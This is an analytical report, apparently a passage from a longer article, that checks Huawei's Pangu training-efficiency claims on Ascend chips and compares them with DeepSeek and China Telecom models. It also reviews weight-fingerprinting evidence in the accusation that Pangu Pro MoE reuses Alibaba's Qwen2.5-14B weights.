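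Huawei's headline is that MFU rose from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 NPUs to 30.0 percent on about 6,000, while throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. Part of the gain in throughput simply came from the larger cluster. Per chip, it rose about 1.6 times, which agrees with the MFU ratio of 30.0/18.9 ≈ 1.59. (The table of gains puts the starting point on 6,000 chips too, an inconsistency that Huawei doesn't explain.)

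The throughput also fits the measured step time. One copy of the model occupies 8 × 16 = 128 chips, so "6K" probably means 6,144 chips, or 48 copies. Huawei reports a pipeline bubble of 10.49 percent, which corresponds to 64 micro-batches per copy under the bubble formula, or 3,072 in total. At 1.46 million tokens per second, a step of 17.20 seconds covers 25.1 million tokens, or about 8,170 per micro-batch, which is very close to 8,192, a power of two. This agreement between figures from three different parts of the paper makes the throughput credible.

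The MFU is harder to reproduce:

- Work per token: 6 × 39 billion = 234 billion operations.
- Work per second: 234 billion × 1.46 million ≈ 342,000 TFLOP/s for the cluster.
- Per chip: about 57 TFLOP/s with 6,000 chips, or 56 with 6,144.

If 56 TFLOP/s is 30 percent of the peak, the peak would be about 185 TFLOP/s, well below the 910B's 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, or 295 for the matrix units alone. *Pangu Ultra MoE* doesn't state what peak or how many operations per token Huawei used, but some choices of these figures could narrow the gap.

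The largest addition is attention, because the rule of six leaves out the comparisons between tokens. If the attention heads had the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3's and each micro-batch held two texts of 4,096 tokens, these comparisons added 26 percent to the work. Only half of them are necessary, because each token needs to be compared only with earlier ones. With one text of 8,192 tokens per micro-batch, attention would add 52 percent. Huawei also trained an extra layer that predicts one more token ahead. Judging by the timings in the paper, this layer and the output stage add at most about 4 percent.

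| Work counted | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU at a peak of 295 | MFU at a peak of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 operations per active parameter | 56 | 19% | 14% |
| The same plus necessary attention, texts of 4,096 tokens | 63 | 21% | 16% |
| The same plus all attention, texts of 4,096 tokens | 70 | 24% | 18% |
| The same plus all attention, texts of 8,192 tokens, and the extra layer | 88 | 30% | 22% |

So 30 percent is attainable only if Huawei counted computation generously and divided by the lower peak. It may also have counted repeated computation, which MFU is supposed to exclude. The 1.6-fold gain doesn't depend on these choices, as long as Huawei calculated MFU the same way before and after. Comparing the 30 percent with other companies' MFU figures is much less reliable.

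Comparing chip-hours avoids the problem. Huawei's throughput works out to about 1.17 million chip-hours per trillion tokens, about 6.5 times the 180,000 that DeepSeek needed on Nvidia's H800 for a model of almost the same design. Much of the difference comes from the H800's higher peak speed and from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications, which doubles that peak.

Huawei then published a higher MFU figure. The Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported that MFU had risen from 30 to 41 percent on a cluster of about 10,000 chips, less than a month after the early-May results. The gain came from better overlap, memory management and kernels, and from dividing attention work more evenly. If throughput rose in proportion, the gap to DeepSeek shrank to a little under five times.

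### Why sparse models use the chips less well

Even 41 percent is below the 52 percent MFU that Huawei reported for the dense Pangu Ultra. Sparse models generally have a lower MFU because they do less arithmetic for the same or greater overhead. With 8 of 256 experts in use, the average expert processes only one token in 32, so the matrices it multiplies are smaller and the chip spends a larger share of its time loading weights. The chips must also sort tokens by expert, send them across the network and collect the results, none of which counts as useful arithmetic.

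Because of these losses, Huawei saved little or no training time per token by using a sparse model before the later improvements. At 30 percent MFU, Pangu Ultra MoE processed about 240 tokens per second per chip. The dense Pangu Ultra processed an estimated 190 to 260, although each token needed about 3.5 times as much arithmetic.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* does not state how many tokens the model was trained on. 环球网 mentions more than 18 TB of data, but terabytes measure storage, and the outlet may have meant 18 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens at 1.46 million per second would take about 143 days.

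### Results against DeepSeek-R1

Huawei again compared the finished model with DeepSeek-R1. The table also gives Pangu Ultra's scores where Huawei published them for the same test. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 | Pangu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 81.3 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.0 | 70.0 | – |
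| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.3 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 70.3 | 63.7 | – |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 87.1 | 85.8 | – |

Pangu Ultra MoE was about as good as DeepSeek's R1 overall, with a clear lead only on Chinese factual questions. It was no better than Huawei's dense model, but it needed less than a third of the arithmetic to generate each token.

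### Open weights and openPangu-2.0

In September 2025, Huawei promised to fully open its openPangu models. On 15 October it released the weights of openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1, along with a compressed 8-bit version. Huawei says running the full model takes at least 32 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each. The model can answer quickly or reason at length first. Its version number suggests that it isn't exactly the model Huawei tested in May, so testing it would not strictly verify the May scores.

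The release lets outsiders compare the weights with those of other models, as HonestAGI had done with the smaller Pangu Pro MoE. It cannot prove that Huawei trained the model on Ascend chips, because weights don't show which chips were used to train them. The technical detail in Huawei's papers, including timings that agree with one another, remains the best support for that claim.

Huawei's next large model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, was smaller. Released on 31 July 2026, it has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens. Yu Chengdong, the Huawei executive who had announced it in June, attributed its size to a chip shortage, saying that most of the computing power went to other Chinese companies and Huawei kept little for itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.7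 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of Pangu Ultra's, so the model is not evidence that Huawei can now manage bigger training runs on Ascend than it did in early 2025.

Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) names the 910B as the training chip and suggests that the 505-billion-parameter model could be the first open model above 500 billion parameters trained without Nvidia. But the 718-billion-parameter release came nine months earlier. The training chip is also uncertain, because 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) describes a system tuned for the CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs.

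TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei released the code for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in September 2026. The code makes the hardware claim easier to check than the weights do, since others with Ascend chips can run it and measure its speed. On 15 November an updated model, openPangu-2.1-Pro, appeared on Huawei's cloud service, with improvements for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026) does not give the model's size. Huawei withdrew the hosted 2.0 models on 30 November, according to IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026).

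### Other developers on Ascend

The strongest evidence that Ascend training works outside Huawei comes from China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) describes a series of the company's MoE models, with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, all trained from start to finish on Ascend.

China Telecom's newer Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the usual American training software. It released the weights and a 32-page technical report, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (China Research Collective, 2026) puts the combined speed of 384 of these chips at about 289,000 TFLOP/s, or about 750 each. On paper, the cluster was therefore about twice as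 fast as the one that trained Pangu Ultra, which had the same number of chips.

Both of Huawei's big releases are larger than Xing4.1-Preview, although Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, calls it the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology. It is also doubtful that the 910C is entirely Chinese, because TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean memory in its samples of the chip.

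In a third, more limited example, a group that includes Huawei reported post-training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs. Post-training adapts a finished model and usually takes far less computation than the original training. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes training as the work that Chinese companies have had the most trouble moving off Nvidia chips.

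That was still the case in November 2026. 云鹏 (2026) writes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that many Chinese teams run models on domestic chips, but very few have trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters on them from scratch. Leaving Nvidia's software means adapting the kernels, the communication between chips and sometimes the model's design, and then keeping thousands of chips running without failures. Running a finished model needs fewer chips, and a fault is much less disruptive. China Telecom also had Huawei's help. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) relays Huawei's own announcement of the model, and engineers from both companies presented the work together. It is not yet clear how well a developer would manage without such support.

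### Distance from the frontier

None of these models is at the frontier of late 2026. Huawei acknowledges in its technical report that openPangu-2.0 clearly trails the best models in complex software engineering, and 智东西 notes that the report contains no comparison with other companies' models.

In its November 2026 rankings, the Chinese testing organization SuperCLUE placed Xing4.1-Preview joint third for agent tasks with 96.2 points and third for coding with 73.3, according to DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash led the agent ranking, both with 96.6. "Flash" is their developers' label for smaller, faster models, and scores this close to 100 do little to distinguish good models. The coding result is more informative, because Xing4.1-Preview finished 10 points ahead of an earlier DeepSeek Flash model. Developers can thus train a competitive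 mid-sized model on Ascend chips, but no developer has yet used them to train one that matches the strongest models.

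## July 2025 onward: the HonestAGI accusation, Huawei's reply and later tests of the method

HonestAGI said that Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The accusation covered neither of the two Ultra models, which are much larger. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Huawei divided the model's experts into equal groups, and the router chooses the same number from each group. If the groups are on different chips, every chip gets the same amount of work, which avoids the uneven load that Huawei had to correct in Pangu Ultra MoE.

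Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025. HonestAGI posted its analysis on GitHub on 4 July, and Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Much of the press coverage dates from 7 July. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub on an unknown date, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* points to a copy in the Wayback Machine.

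Little is known about the accusers. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) lists six names, which may be pseudonyms, with one shared e-mail address and no institution. It declares no outside funding or competing interests. The accusers' identity matters less than it would if the accusation rested on their testimony, because anyone can download both models and repeat the calculation.

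### The fingerprint

The method uses the four attention matrices in each layer. The query (Q) and key (K) matrices determine which other tokens a token draws on, the value (V) matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output (O) matrix turns the result into the layer's contribution. For each kind of matrix, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the standard deviation of all the numbers in the matrix, layer by layer. Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE both have 48 layers, so each model yields 48 values.
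2. Subtract the mean of these values and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences of scale and leaves the shape of the curve from the first layer to the last.
3. Correlate the curve with the other model's curve.

In symbols, with σ for the standard deviation in layer *l*, and μ and *s* for the mean and standard deviation of a model's *L* values:

$$\hat{\sigma}_l = \frac{\sigma_l - \mu}{s}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{\sigma}_l^{\,A}\,\hat{\sigma}_l^{\,B}$$

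A correlation of 1 means the two curves have the same shape. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B.

They also checked models with a known parent. Nvidia had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models' curves were almost identical. The closest parallel to the alleged copying was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its curves also stayed close to its parent's.

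The curves for the feed-forward networks of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B also nearly coincided, while those for Qwen2.5-14B and an older Qwen MoE model differed clearly. The resemblance is relevant because upcycling starts by copying the feed-forward networks, but the comparison relies on graphs and only one contrasting pair.

The models use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had kept Qwen's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) for tokens in both vocabularies and started the others from random values, but they did not test this.

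### Huawei's reply

Huawei said it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend hardware and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder summarizes this as a claim that the model was trained from scratch. The denial covers both upcycling and ordinary continued training.

Reuters also reports a claim that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large model built entirely on Ascend chips. Taken literally, the claim contradicts Huawei's papers on PanGu-α and Pangu Ultra, though the original wording may have been narrower.

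Huawei acknowledged using other developers' code and said it had done so in line with the relevant standards (Zhang Yushuo, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's evidence concerned the weights, but some coverage treated the use of code as the main issue. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025) describes the accusation as one of repackaging Qwen's "code and architecture".

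A model's code describes its calculations, while its weights hold what it learned in training. A developer can take Qwen's code, set the weights to random numbers and train a new model from scratch. Reused code, even with Alibaba's copyright notice in it, therefore doesn't show that Huawei reused Qwen's weights, and permission to use the code doesn't answer the accusation that it did.

Reusing the weights could have been legal, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify and sell the model if they pass on the licence and keep the required notices. If Huawei reused the weights without saying so, it would have failed to give attribution and given a false account of how it made the model.

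Huawei's statement, as it appears in press reports, contains no analysis of the weights and no explanation for the correlation. Alibaba has made no known public comment.

### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

A high correlation between two smooth curves is weak evidence of a common origin. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the 48 values are not independent observations. Two curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly whatever the reason for the rise. For example, the numbers from 1 to 48 and their squares have a correlation of 0.97, even though their curves have different shapes.

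The comparison group also included too few developers to show how often unrelated models reach 0.9. Its 66 pairs came from only twelve models. Yoon and colleagues name 14 models in their set-up, nine of them from Alibaba. The others are Pangu Pro MoE, two Llama models, an Nvidia model derived from one of those Llama models, and OLMoE, a small MoE model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The scores within the Qwen family suggest another explanation. Models of different sizes can have similar curves because their developer used the same training recipe, even if each model started from its own random weights. Huawei could have followed a recipe close to Alibaba's. The checks on known descendants don't exclude this, because they show that copies score high without showing that independent models score low.

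A larger study, *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), later found this weakness in practice. It compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models: pairs with independent origins, different-sized models from one series, and pairs that share a base model. HonestAGI's statistic separated the first two kinds poorly; their scores overlapped substantially around 0.92. It did give high scores to pairs with a shared base.

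The score for Pangu Pro MoE is therefore what one would expect if it descended from Qwen, but pairs without a common base can score high too. (The 0.92 is not exactly comparable with HonestAGI's 0.927, because Chen and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1.)

Their own measure separated the groups better, although it is nearly the same calculation. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Since weights average close to zero, this is almost exactly the standard deviation times a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. The main difference is that they include the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices, and this probably explains much of the improvement. That makes HonestAGI's feed-forward graphs more interesting than its headline number, but HonestAGI published no correlations for those graphs.

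Other fingerprints also give some unrelated models high similarity scores. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested REEF, a method that compares models' internal activity on the same text. REEF gave Mistral-7B and the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B a similarity of 0.83, just below the 0.85 to 0.89 it gave to real descendants of Mistral-7B. The paper's own method compares products of attention matrices, which do not change if someone reorders or rescales the weights in matching ways. It gave the same pair 0.06, but gave 0.50 to Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, which are also unrelated.

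In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present a public tool that combines four kinds of fingerprint, including HonestAGI's. On 13 models with documented parents, it identified every parent, and it reported no false matches in 107 comparisons with models that were not the parent. They cite the Pangu dispute as a reason for building the tool, and write that people argued for days over the score of 0.927 until they saw it beside the scores of unrelated pairs. But they took the scores for unrelated pairs, 0.3 to 0.7, from HonestAGI and did not test Pangu Pro MoE themselves, so their account does not independently confirm the accusation.

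### A direct comparison of the weights

Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University published much stronger evidence in August 2025. In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) compared Pangu Pro MoE directly with Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Huawei's model reuses Qwen's weights. The method tests whether individual channels in one model correspond to individual channels in the other. A channel here is one position in the list of numbers that represents a token, and both models have 5,120 channels.

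The order and orientation of the channels are arbitrary. If two developers train models separately from random weights, there is no reason for their channels to match, even if the models learn the same facts. A model derived from another starts with that model's channels. Further training changes their values, and someone who wants to hide the origin could shuffle them, but each channel still corresponds to one in the original model.

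To find it, Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that the two tokenizers share, about two thirds of each vocabulary. If *E* and *E*′ are the tables of their embeddings in the two models, with one row per token and one column per channel, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Multiply the tables to get *E*′ᵀ*E*, which compares every channel of one model with every channel of the other.
2. Extract from this product the rotation *U* that best aligns the two tables.
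3. Find the one-to-one pairing of channels, *P*, that best matches this rotation, and measure the match by the trace *c* = Tr(*PU*ᵀ).

If the best rotation merely reorders channels, *c* reaches its maximum, which equals the number of channels, *n*. If the models are unrelated, *U* should be a random rotation. Zhang estimates the probability of a match at least as good by chance as:

$$p \lesssim n! \cdot e^{-c^2/2}$$

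The factor *n*! accounts for the search through every possible pairing. With 5,120 channels, the estimate falls below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 278, so a smaller value would not be evidence. The measured value was 3,862, or 75 percent of the maximum. The attention matrices and the shared expert also matched Qwen's.

Zhang applied the method to other pairs as well, including some with a known history.

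| Pair | Relationship | Estimated probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Heavy continued training | 10^−1,384,545 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Upcycling | 10^−361,049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | Smaller model cut from the larger | 10^−6,918 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Independent | Not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | Independent, similar design | Not significant |
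| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | Disputed | 10^−3,222,373 |

The DeepSeek and Kimi pair suggests that a similar architecture alone doesn't produce a match. Zhang also trained four small models, using two random seeds and two sets of text. Models matched when they shared a seed and didn't when their seeds differed, regardless of the text they were trained on. Similar training data would therefore not explain the result for Pangu.

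A shared random seed could in principle explain similar embedding tables, but Huawei and Alibaba would have needed the same starting numbers in the same arrangement. Because their tokenizers differ, a given token would probably also have occupied a different row in each table. Such a coincidence is far less likely than reuse of weights.

The exact probabilities are not very reliable. Zhang warns that rounding errors might, in an unlucky case, have doubled the measured trace, though halving it still gives a probability of about 10^−790,000 under the same formula. A more serious concern is that the formula assumes independently trained embeddings are randomly rotated relative to one another, which may not be true. The negative results for unrelated models are the best evidence against this concern, but there are only a few of them.

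The test also cannot show which model came first or who at Huawei knew about the reuse. Zhang infers the direction of reuse from the dates, as Qwen2.5-14B appeared about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE. Zhang classifies the case as "comprehensive obfuscation", but a match between channels does not establish that anyone tried to hide the origin.

Zhang's result makes it very likely that Pangu Pro MoE descends from Qwen2.5-14B, contrary to Huawei's statement. The main reservation is that the result comes from one researcher, and nobody is known to have repeated the test independently. Huawei is not known to have replied. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote in July 2026 that no neutral party had been able to rerun HonestAGI's numbers, but Zhang's method runs on an ordinary PC in under an hour, and Huawei had published the weights.

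The same approach could be used to compare the 718-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3, whose design it closely resembles. The Pangu model is wider, but that would not rule out a comparison, since Zhang found a clear match between Llama-3.1-8B and a descendant with half as many channels. No published test of the Pangu model against DeepSeek-V3 is known.

### The anonymous letter

In July 2025, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu published a letter with a different accusation. The writer alleged that Huawei had made an earlier 135-billion-parameter model by repackaging Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, but said the team had trained a later model of the same size from scratch. The later model appears to be Pangu Ultra.

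The letter is unverified testimony. Nobody outside Huawei can test its claims about either model with a weight fingerprint, because Huawei has not published the weights. The letter's exemption of the later model counts slightly in Huawei's favour, since a writer who wanted only to damage the company had no need to include it. But a writer who had worked on that model might have wanted to defend it. Huawei's statement of 5 July concerned Pangu Pro MoE, and the company is not known to have replied publicly to the letter.

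### The effect on Huawei's credibility

HonestAGI accused Huawei of possible "fabrication in technical reporting" and suggested that the motive was pressure to show quickly what Ascend chips could do. Zhang wrote more cautiously that the finding raises concerns about the reliability of the Pangu Pro MoE report. These concerns also apply, to some degree, to the Ultra models, because outsiders depend on Huawei's word for how it trained them too. If Huawei gave a false account of one model's origin, that would be a reason to want better evidence about the others, but it wouldn't show that Huawei copied them.

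It also would not show that the Ascend training was fictitious. According to Yoon and colleagues, Huawei reported training Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens, though they give 15 trillion elsewhere in the same paper. At six operations per active parameter per token, 13 trillion tokens require about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 12 percent of the compute for Pangu Ultra. If Huawei did that much training on Ascend, the run was substantial even if it started from Qwen's weights. However, the token count comes from the report whose reliability is in question.

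A year later, the dispute was still being discussed in the literature on copied models. Bin Adil and Aamir list it with two disputes from 2024. One was over Llama3-V, a project that had largely copied a Chinese model, and the other was over Reflection-70B, which did not perform as advertised. They treat the Pangu case as unresolved and do not mention Zhang's test. There is little sign that the dispute hurt the chips commercially. China Telecom, which had its own reasons to check whether training on Ascend chips worked, used them to train Xing4.1-Preview in 2026.
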